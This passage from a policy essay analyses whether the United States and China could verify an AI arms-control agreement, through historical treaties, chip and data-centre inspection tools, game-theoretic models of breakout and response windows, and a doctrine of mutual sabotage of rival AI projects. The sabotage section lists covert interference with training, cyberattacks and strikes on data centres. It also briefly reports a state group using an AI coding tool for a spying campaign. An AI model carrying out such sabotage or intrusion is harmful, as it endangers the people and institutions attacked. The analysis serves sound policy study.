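Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what A and B together save by having a deal, which is the most A can offer B for complying. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished B, and *k* is the cost of an attempt. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

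Suppose, for illustration, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If λ is 5%, A must be able to notice at least 16% of attempts. If λ is 10%, it must notice at least 44%. Now suppose any monitoring that catches more than 30% of attempts would also show A where to strike. A deal is then possible when λ is 5% but not when it is 10%. The faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival has to watch it, and the harder it is to do so without learning where to strike.

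If rivals can monitor compliance with satellites and spies, they can sign an agreement without admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal. An open deal requires inspectors or other cooperation, which raises the security problem of giving a rival access.

This theory does not require the two sides to be equally strong, because the terms can favour the stronger one. Coe and Vaynman add that even a government determined to stay superior should prefer to do so as cheaply as possible. But their model assumes that both sides know each other's strength and what would happen without a deal. If each side expects to win the race, they may find no terms acceptable to both, however good the monitoring is.

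#### Iraq

Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three settings. In the first, the United States and its allies wanted proof after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

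Saddam Hussein had another reason to obstruct the inspectors, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents on inspection teams. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

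Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this problem, Iraq would have let inspectors in everywhere and there would have been no war. The evidence about Saddam's fears is strong. It is less certain that the United States, which wanted him gone, would have left him in power once it was sure he had no weapons.

#### The great powers between the wars

In the 1920s and 1930s, governments limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Britain's Admiralty considered inspections of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary".

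Aircraft were much harder to monitor, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. British officials complained of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Armies were almost as hard to monitor, since a country with conscription could call up trained reservists at short notice. Checking limits on either would have required inspectors on the ground, as the Allies had in Germany after 1919, and France insisted on them.

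Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and if France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. American officials worried that inspections would show Japan how weakly the United States defended the Philippines.

#### The superpowers

During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman argue that a missile freeze that failed in 1964 succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved. American negotiators dropped their demand for inspectors and limited launchers instead of the missiles themselves, because satellites could count launchers.

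The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) between the superpowers included inspections. It banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. At first the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised they did not want Soviet inspectors roaming around their own factories either.

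American engineers then designed a sensor for the gate of a Soviet missile plant. It could detect a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the details of a permitted one made there. Soviet political leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so the two sides had been far from parity in this class of weapon.

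### Which explanation fits which case

| Case | Parity | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Poor on the signing, better on Japan's exit | Good on why it covered only warships, poor on Japan's exit |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Good | Good |
| NPT, 1968 | Poor for most members, fair for the superpowers | Good, since inspectors visit mainly civilian sites |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Fair, if parity means equal vulnerability | Good |
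| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Poor | Good on the cheating, poor on the signing |
| SALT II, 1979 | Fair on the equal ceilings, poor on ratification | Fair, since senators also doubted they could catch cheating |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Poor | Good |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Fair, since the two sides were very unequal and no deal held | Good |

Monitoring explains more of these cases than parity does, but the selection of cases favours it. Coe and Vaynman chose Iraq and the INF Treaty to illustrate their theory, and no comparable search was made for cases that suit parity. Some of the "good" marks are also easy to earn. Almost any government that rejects a treaty can cite its security, so a refusal is only weak evidence that inspections were the real obstacle.

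The two missile freezes show how hard it is to separate the explanations. Between 1964 and 1972, American satellites improved and the Soviet Union caught up in launchers, and either change could have made agreement possible. Both were probably necessary. Better satellites explain why SALT I limited silos instead of missiles, and the build-up in launchers explains why Soviet leaders no longer thought a freeze would leave them permanently inferior.

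These cases don't establish a general rule. Historians remember treaties and famous failures better than the many rivals who never started talks. Showing that parity makes agreement more likely would require comparing how often evenly matched and unequal rivals reached deals, including all the pairs that never tried. The evidence on verification also comes mostly from nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones outside the nuclear field since the Second World War, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so they are important but not necessarily typical.

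### Where AI differs

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that inspectors would have nothing to count under an AI agreement, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change in a country's inventory. They also say that computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They state that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that makes this case.

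The essay is right that models are hard to track, since anyone can copy them, but it overstates the difficulty of tracking hardware. It recommends strict export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, which would make little sense if governments could not track them at all. Smuggling, which the essay also describes, and rented computing would still make a count of chips less reliable than a count of missile silos.

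Even a perfect count of launchers or chips could miss differences in capability. SALT I limited launchers, but both superpowers went on putting more warheads on each missile, so countries with the same number of launchers could have unequal arsenals. Better algorithms could similarly increase AI capability under a cap on compute, so two countries with equal numbers of chips might still have unequal AI systems.

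AI's civilian uses make it harder to limit, because a data centre that trains a medical model can later train a cyber weapon. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says that arms control works better when there are clear lines around what it covers, and is harder to sustain when many actors have access to a technology. The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s but never managed to limit aircraft, and AI is more like aircraft in this respect.

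Governments owned the missiles they limited in 1972, but private companies develop most frontier AI. This could make inspections easier to accept, since Coe and Vaynman expect them to be safer at civilian sites that hold few military secrets. It would help less if the same data centres serve armed forces and intelligence agencies, or hold models that a rival would like to steal. Coe and Vaynman also think inspections threaten a closed state more than an open one, because they can reveal much that its government keeps from the public. China might therefore have more to fear from inspections than the United States, even if the two were level in models and compute.

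AI also changes much faster than fleets or missile forces. Negotiators took about two and a half years to conclude SALT I. At the recent pace, the best AI models would gain about 35 points on Epoch AI's index in that time, more than four times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that uncertainty about AI's future military value will make great powers reluctant to accept any limits on its development. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, fast progress raises the chance that a secret effort succeeds before anyone notices, so AI rivals would need to monitor each other more closely than the navies of 1922, which had years to notice a new battleship.

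## Checking compliance and having time to respond to a breach

The United States and China have no system for checking each other's AI work. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the two countries' planned channel for warning each other of AI incidents was not yet working, and that officials still had to work out how to share methods of testing advanced systems. American companies that signed the Trump administration's AI accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but these domestic audits give Beijing nothing to inspect.

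*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both American and Chinese authors, argues that verification could widen the scope for the two countries to cooperate on risks that cross borders.

### What inspectors could check

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware tools by how close they are to use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through the options for chips, data centres and models, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check limits on research. Their judgements add up to roughly this:

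| Tool | What it would show | What it would expose | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | How many chips an owner admits to having, and their stated use | The size of the owner's capacity | Yes, but nobody checks the figures independently |
| Chip registry and counts | Whether declared chips exist and stay in place | Where the data centres are and who buys chips | Counting on site, yes; a registry could follow soon |
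| Data-centre inspection | Whether equipment is present, running or switched off | Layout and security arrangements | Yes, if the host allows it |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a job was what the owner said it was | Code and data, unless both sides trust the facility | No |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where a chip is | Little else | Soon, in a basic form |
| Chips that measure or limit their own use | How much computation took place, and whether it stayed within the rules | Little if the design is secure, a great deal if it is not | No |
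| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and the intentions behind them | Whatever the person knows | Yes |
| Review of code and research plans | Whether staff are working on prohibited methods | Research ideas and trade secrets | Partly |

Declarations by developers are the cheapest way to check compliance, but also the weakest. Ansari finds that rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies could supply some evidence, since their billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It reached 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against a hardware owner who disguises the training.

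Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips, install cameras and return to check that nothing had moved. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. But inspectors would also learn things that could help an attacker or a thief, a problem Coe and Vaynman describe for weapons sites.

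Inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for just by counting them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a record of its jobs and that inspectors confirm as many as they can. The owner would then have to show that the unconfirmed chip time is too little for a prohibited training run. Suppose a site has 1,000 units of chip time a year and a prohibited run would need 100. Inspectors would have to confirm more than 900 units. If better algorithms cut the amount needed for a prohibited run to 50, inspectors would have to confirm more than 950.

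Inspectors could verify a computing job by rerunning part of it and comparing the results. They would need the owner's code and data, and a data centre that both governments trusted to keep secrets. Scher and Thiergart consider this very difficult. A less intrusive idea is to slow the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still run models for users but the groups cannot efficiently train a large model together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that neither government has to trust the other's chips. Inspectors would get raw evidence of how the owner used its compute, but they would still need to check it against the rules.

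Chips that report their location and computation would reduce the need for visits. A chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from several dozen servers around the world, because the reply cannot travel faster than light. Measuring computation is harder. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but the company designed those counters for debugging, not to withstand tampering by a government. The H100's protected computing mode does not yet cover jobs that run on many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands.

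Ansari cites estimates that on-chip measurement would take 18 months to four years to develop fully, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chipmakers started in 2027, governments could start relying on it sometime between about 2032 and 2035. Ansari thinks the right standard is hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip will withstand every attack by a state that physically holds it.

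### Hidden chips and forbidden research

All of these checks apply to chips inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* divides compliance into supervising known chips, keeping track of new ones, and finding hidden ones. The first two are manageable because inspectors can, as a last resort, have a known site's power cut off, and because new chips come from very few places. One Taiwanese company makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch firm builds the most advanced chipmaking machines.

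Hidden chips are the weakest point in checking compliance. Public sources are enough to trace roughly three-quarters of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them, though often not to a particular building. Satellites can spot very large data centres by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. Detection gets harder as algorithms improve, because a smaller site can then do the same forbidden work. Intelligence agencies can probably find more than academics, but how much more is secret.

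Limits on research are even harder to check. Counting chips does little to detect early experiments, since developers worked out about half of the algorithmic advances in two well-known models on a handful of chips. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers need far more compute to find out which ones are useful, and these larger tests are easier to notice.

People are therefore the best source of information about secret projects. Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most useful tools for finding them, and suggests rewards and asylum for informants and their families. The American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 under a similar reward scheme. Fairly few people do the work that matters, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide.

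Inspectors could adapt methods from other industries to check organisations that declare their work. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI company could also accept a resident auditor, or it could reveal less by letting software read its code and report only likely violations. But a formal right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and no member has ever done so.

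Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The tools may also become less useful once AI systems can do most AI research, because a secret project will then need chips but few human experts, so fewer people could reveal it.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, calculates how long a leader and a follower that both pause would have to respond to a breach. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. From that point, the leader would need 18 months at full speed to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

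The follower improves in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Its monthly progress is

own research + δ × gap,

where the gap is the distance between the two countries' capabilities and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose the gap is 100 units when the leader halts. With values that fit the simplest version of the model, diffusion closes 13.3 units in the first month and own research closes 3.4. At that pace the follower would draw level in six months. But as it approaches the leader, there is less left to learn. When the gap is down to 10 units, diffusion contributes only 1.3 a month and own research still 3.4. The follower therefore needs 12 months, twice its original lag. The general formula is

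catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/δ,

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. Here it is about 3.9. In the full model, where better AI also speeds up research, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

If both countries pause, the gap stays fixed, but both keep adding chips, and in the model compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out after one year does its own research twice as fast as it would have at the start, and catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. After two years, it would catch up in 5.7 months. A government that monitored only the AI systems would see no change over those two years, although its time to respond had halved.

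### What monitoring has to achieve

The catch-up time becomes the leader's response window once any delay in restarting its own programme has been subtracted. Gan then asks whether monitoring can deter a breakout within that window at a price both countries will pay. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
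| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

A breakout brings 3.2 only if the rival fails to respond in time. If monitors catch it within the window, the rival restarts and both countries get 1. The restart is a credible threat because 1 is better than the 0.6 from waiting. A country therefore has no reason to break out when

(chance of being caught × 1) + (chance of escaping × 3.2) ≤ 2.5.

Deterrence requires only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. If monitors make *m* findings a month on average, the chance that they catch a breakout within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. With a 12-month window, monitors could deter a breakout even if they would take 31 months on average to notice one.

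Both countries also have to want the agreement after paying for it. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race. If monitoring costs each country 27*m*, neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Cooperation is possible as long as

0.383/*w* ≤ 0.056,

which means that the window must be at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying |
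|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter a breakout, but the agreement would be worth less to each country than racing, which is worth 1.

Gan finds two ways to postpone that date. If the follower agrees to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors check that it does, the pause becomes safer and more valuable, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Either a two-month delay in responding or compute that doubles every three months instead of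 six brings the date forward to month 10.9.

In this model, monitoring can deter a breakout and still be unlikely to catch one in time. At the 32% threshold, a country that broke out anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, monitors would catch a breakout in time only about 49% of the time at the start of the pause, when the window is longest. A government that feared subjugation would probably demand far better odds.

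### What parity does to the response window

The follower in the main example is very weak on its own. Its research capacity is what it would get from 1.7% of the leader's compute, a larger gap than the 30-to-1 ratio between the estimated training runs of Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. Gan also tries stronger followers, all still six months behind:

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Diffusion's share of its initial progress | Months to catch up at the start | Last month of cooperation |
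|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | Never |

The last follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it. It has to repeat the leader's previous six months of progress, but it has more compute than the leader had then, so it needs only 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, because the shortest acceptable window would fall to 3.4 months. By the same formulas, the agreement would last only about five months.

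If both countries pause at the same level of capability, however, any secret advance puts one of them ahead at once, so there is no catch-up time to measure. Gan instead asks how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress at the start of the period. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible. If the lead must be nine months, cooperation lasts until month 5.7, and if it must be 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

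If only an 18-month lead is decisive, equally matched countries can cooperate until month 22.8, longer than the unequal countries in the main example. But this comparison makes parity look better than it should, because the main example counts the follower's breakout as decisive as soon as it passes the leader. If the follower also needed an 18-month lead, it would have to catch up before building that lead, which would take longer than building it from an equal start.

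Parity can still help by making the follower less tempted to break out. In the main example, each country expects an equal share of control if they race. If the leader instead expects 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9. This supports Goldstein and Salib's argument that rivals with even odds have more reason to agree. But the extra compute that would improve the follower's odds would also shorten the leader's response window.

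### Which numbers are assumptions

Most of the inputs are judgements or choices:

- The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month full-speed period come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. So does the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which helps to set the model's risk figures.
- Gan chose the growth of compute, the cost of monitoring, the leader's equal share of control and the values behind the payoffs.
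- The importance of diffusion follows from fitting the model to the assumed lag and catch-up time. Nobody has measured it directly.

The 12 months are therefore a starting assumption, not a finding. The six-month lag is within the range of the 2026 measurements, but those measurements compared released AI systems, while the model describes a future in which AI already does much of the research.

The payoffs are also based on a lower risk of catastrophe than the scenario from which Gan takes the timing. The risk is 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race, whereas a race in the scenario carries an 80% risk. At 80%, the leader would at first rather wait than restart and join the race, so its threat to respond to a breach is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. If a race carries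 only a 28% risk, a pause offers so little benefit that cooperation ends almost as soon as it starts.

Gan also fixes the window for responding to a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If this window shrinks like the one for responding to a breakout by the follower, cooperation may end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. Being overtaken may also matter less than the model assumes. In the main example, if the follower broke out and the leader waited until the end of the pause, the leader would still be first to build AI better than human scientists, in month 39.6.

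In the model, findings are always true, and monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. False alarms and the exposure of secrets that Coe and Vaynman describe would make cooperation harder, while repeated renewals could make it easier, so the exact months deserve little weight. The more general result, that growing compute shortens the time to respond, holds in every case Gan tests where there is any such time.

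### Chips that enforce the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a second processor sealed in the same tamper-resistant case as each AI chip. Under one kind of agreement, this processor would only report what the chip was doing, while under another it would block prohibited work, so a government could not break out of the agreement simply by ordering its companies to start training.

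Rivals would have to trust the device's design, so they could examine an existing design together or develop a new one jointly. If they could do neither, each side could supply its own processor for every device, which would shut down if the two processors' outputs differed. Each side could also build the protective case for the other's chips, since it would have a strong reason to make the case hard to open. Inspectors would take random samples from the factory. If they tested one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips.

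Aarne and Petrie give a simple condition for such an agreement to hold. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and treat defeat and catastrophe alike as 0. Neither country gains by breaking out when

*V* × (1 − *D*) × *q* < 1,

where *V* is the value of winning a race, *D* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the first mover's chance of winning. If *V* is 1.5 and *D* is 10%, a breakout pays only when *q* is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie expect rapid detection to keep *q* closer to 50%.

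They base the 10% on surveys of researchers and choose 1.5 as a reasonable middle value. If winning were instead worth twice as much as cooperation, a breakout would be worthwhile at any *q* above 56%. Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes cooperation look safer than it would be with a government that expects to survive defeat. The condition leaves out time, although in Gan's terms *q* would rise during a pause as compute grew and the response window shrank.

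By the same formula, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the follower offered it concessions that made cooperation more valuable.

If one country found a way around its chips' built-in limits, it could advance while its rival's chips were still restricted. An agreement that relied only on reports would leave both sides free to respond immediately, but both could then use their large stocks of unrestricted chips to start a sudden race. Aarne and Petrie do not think either kind of agreement is clearly more stable. Neither is ready, because the sealed processor still needs development, although Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

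### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to respond to a breakout without a treaty. This approach is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States can threaten to sabotage any rival project that aims at dominance, and if the threat is credible, no state should start one. Methods of sabotage range from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres.

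A country that can disable a rival's project could respond to a breach that way instead of restarting its own project before the response window closes. Another advantage, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the AI powers already deter each other in this way, because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

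The position may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that frontier projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and covert interference, partly because AI may improve surveillance. That would leave only the threat of a missile strike, which they consider dangerously unstable. A government can absorb the delay from a covert attack without responding in public, but it will find it very hard not to retaliate for a missile attack on its territory.

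It is also unclear what would justify an attack, because an AI project becomes threatening gradually, without an unmistakable event like a missile launch. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds for an attack, signalling intentions and watching rival projects among the problems that technology alone cannot solve. States would also have to find a project before they could threaten it, so they would most need to deter the projects their rivals had hidden best.

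Sabotage is tempting even when nobody has broken a limit, because it slows a competitor. Parity could strengthen that temptation, since a delay of a few months might decide a close race. Katzke and Futerman expect parity to make open attacks less likely, so close rivals might constantly interfere with each other's projects but seldom bomb them.

To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside the data centres. This transparency would presumably reduce the risk of an attack based on a false alarm. It would also require governments to give each other some of the access that an inspection agreement needs, without any promise of restraint in return.

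## How national security and sovereignty limit what states will sign

A government can see an agreement as dangerous to sign even if it would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. The United States and China both treat AI as a national security issue, and critics in each country say the other only wants limits that would hurt its rival.

### What a safer agreement can cost

Suppose a government counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of 100 and domination by its rival as a loss of 40. Without an agreement, it sees a 10% chance of each, so its expected loss is 10 + 4, or 14. An agreement would halve the chance of catastrophe but raise the chance of domination to 30%. The expected loss would then be 5 + 12, or 17, and the government would refuse. It would sign only if it put the chance of catastrophe without an agreement above 16%.

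Signing a limit can raise a state's risk of being dominated, because the same models serve business, espionage and defence. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. Dodge and Hochberg also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, for 80% to 90% of a spying campaign in 2025. The group attacked about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. A government that capped models like these would give up a commercial product and a means of attack and defence.

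Armed forces want the technology too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American use of AI and drones.

A country that stops building frontier models may also come to depend on foreign ones, and the supplier's government can cut off access, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems, so the US government does not want to depend on Chinese models either.

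Inspecting data centres raises the same problem that Coe and Vaynman found at weapons sites, so even an honest government has reasons to keep a rival's inspectors out.

### How AI laws leave security out

Governments have so far kept military and national security uses out of the AI rules they adopt. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. It excludes national defence altogether, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States drafted and China co-sponsored, covers only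 non-military uses.

Trade law has a similar gap, because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may take action they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests. When China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, the United States replied that national security was not suitable for the WTO to judge.

A national security exemption would make a cap on compute ineffective, because a government could move its largest training run under the defence ministry and continue it. A ban on a civilian product can still work with such an exemption, since the military version is usually a different product, but a frontier model is the same whether a company or a defence ministry runs it.

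States might still accept limits on military AI despite these exemptions. Arms treaties have restricted armed forces directly, and they protect sovereignty by letting members leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", and the ABM Treaty allowed the same on six months' notice. An AI agreement with such a clause would need a notice period long enough for the other side to restart its own programme.

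### What Washington says it wants

The Trump administration set out its aims in July 2025 in *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. It describes a race for global dominance in AI, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It calls for less regulation, faster construction of data centres, sales of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. It also calls for the United States to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Dodge and Hochberg, who favour a harder line, complain that the plan mentions China only twice.

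Trump's statements in 2026 were blunter. On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI. He wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mint's *Trump's AI game plan* reported that on 29 September he predicted a winner, a loser and probably no second place. A few days later, the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) suggested that he had ruled out even limited cooperation.

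By 20 November Trump was announcing "joint guardrails" with Xi. At the same press conference he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (2026). He had told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but not to ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained most coherently how these statements fit together. He told CNBC that the race and the rule on human control of military operations were "two very different" matters. The United States had to stay ahead in the race, he said, while the rule had "nothing to do with competition". By that reasoning, Washington can accept a hotline or a ban on fully autonomous attacks, because neither affects its lead, but it would reject a pause. Bessent also called Chinese models dangerous and American frontier labs the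 best defence against them. If he is right, slowing those labs would weaken American security even if China slowed too, unless the Chinese models already in circulation became less dangerous.

### What Beijing says it wants

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions AI more than 50 times in 141 pages. Chu, Chen and Baptista (2026), in *Beijing puts AI, tech investments first in five-year plan*, report that it presents technological dominance as a core national security goal and seeks enough self-sufficiency to protect China from American export controls. The government raised spending on defence and on research by 7% each and enlisted state-owned companies to create demand for Chinese-made chips. The plan also provides for safety, through an AI security system to be built alongside the technology.

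A more detailed plan for electronics followed in September. Its top priority is "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Analysts told the newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, that this meant rebuilding the whole chip industry instead of fixing one weakness at a time.

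Chinese officials describe development as something to defend. After the United States tightened its chip rules in November, China's Commerce Ministry promised to protect the country's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). A ministry that groups development with sovereignty will find it hard to accept a cap on development as a purely technical safety measure.

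In an opinion article for the Global Times, the director of a cyberspace institute at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that Washington treats any narrowing of the technological gap as a threat, and that "arms control" language could be used to write existing gaps into international rules. He added that China would never give up its right to develop advanced technology.

But in the same article, the Fudan director endorsed the principle of reciprocal constraints. He was responding to Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, who had told a conference in Shanghai that the two countries should learn from Cold War arms control. The director thought the comparison deserved serious consideration. He proposed starting with incident reports, emergency channels, human control over critical systems, and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions. None of these would limit how capable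 a model can be, so they would also pass Bessent's test.

### Two opposite charges of bad faith

In a July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing strongly favours AI arms control because it is behind and because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the rules. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

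Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to gain from milder forms of cooperation. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposed in 1953, spread civilian nuclear technology, and some of the equipment and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg think international AI bodies would spread know-how to China in the same way, while regulation delayed the leading country. They recommend denying China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent, and going "as quickly as possible" at home.

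The Fudan director fears a treaty that keeps China second, while Dodge and Hochberg fear one that lets China overtake the United States. The same cap could not have both effects. If both countries complied, the United States would keep its lead and China would lose its chance to catch up. If only the United States complied, China could pull ahead. The outcome depends on whether the United States could detect Chinese cheating, and Dodge and Hochberg believe verification is nearly impossible. But if they are right, Washington should refuse a treaty whatever Beijing's motives, so the claim that China wants one adds little to their case.

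Nearly every measurement in 2026 found that China was behind, but the evidence that it therefore wants arms control is weak. For that claim, Dodge and Hochberg rely on China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and its proposal for a new international organisation. The plan calls for risk testing, shared information and emergency responses, none of which limits capability. Beijing also dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which a government hoping to gain by slowing everyone else down might have welcomed. However, his plan included tighter chip controls, which could also explain the dismissal.

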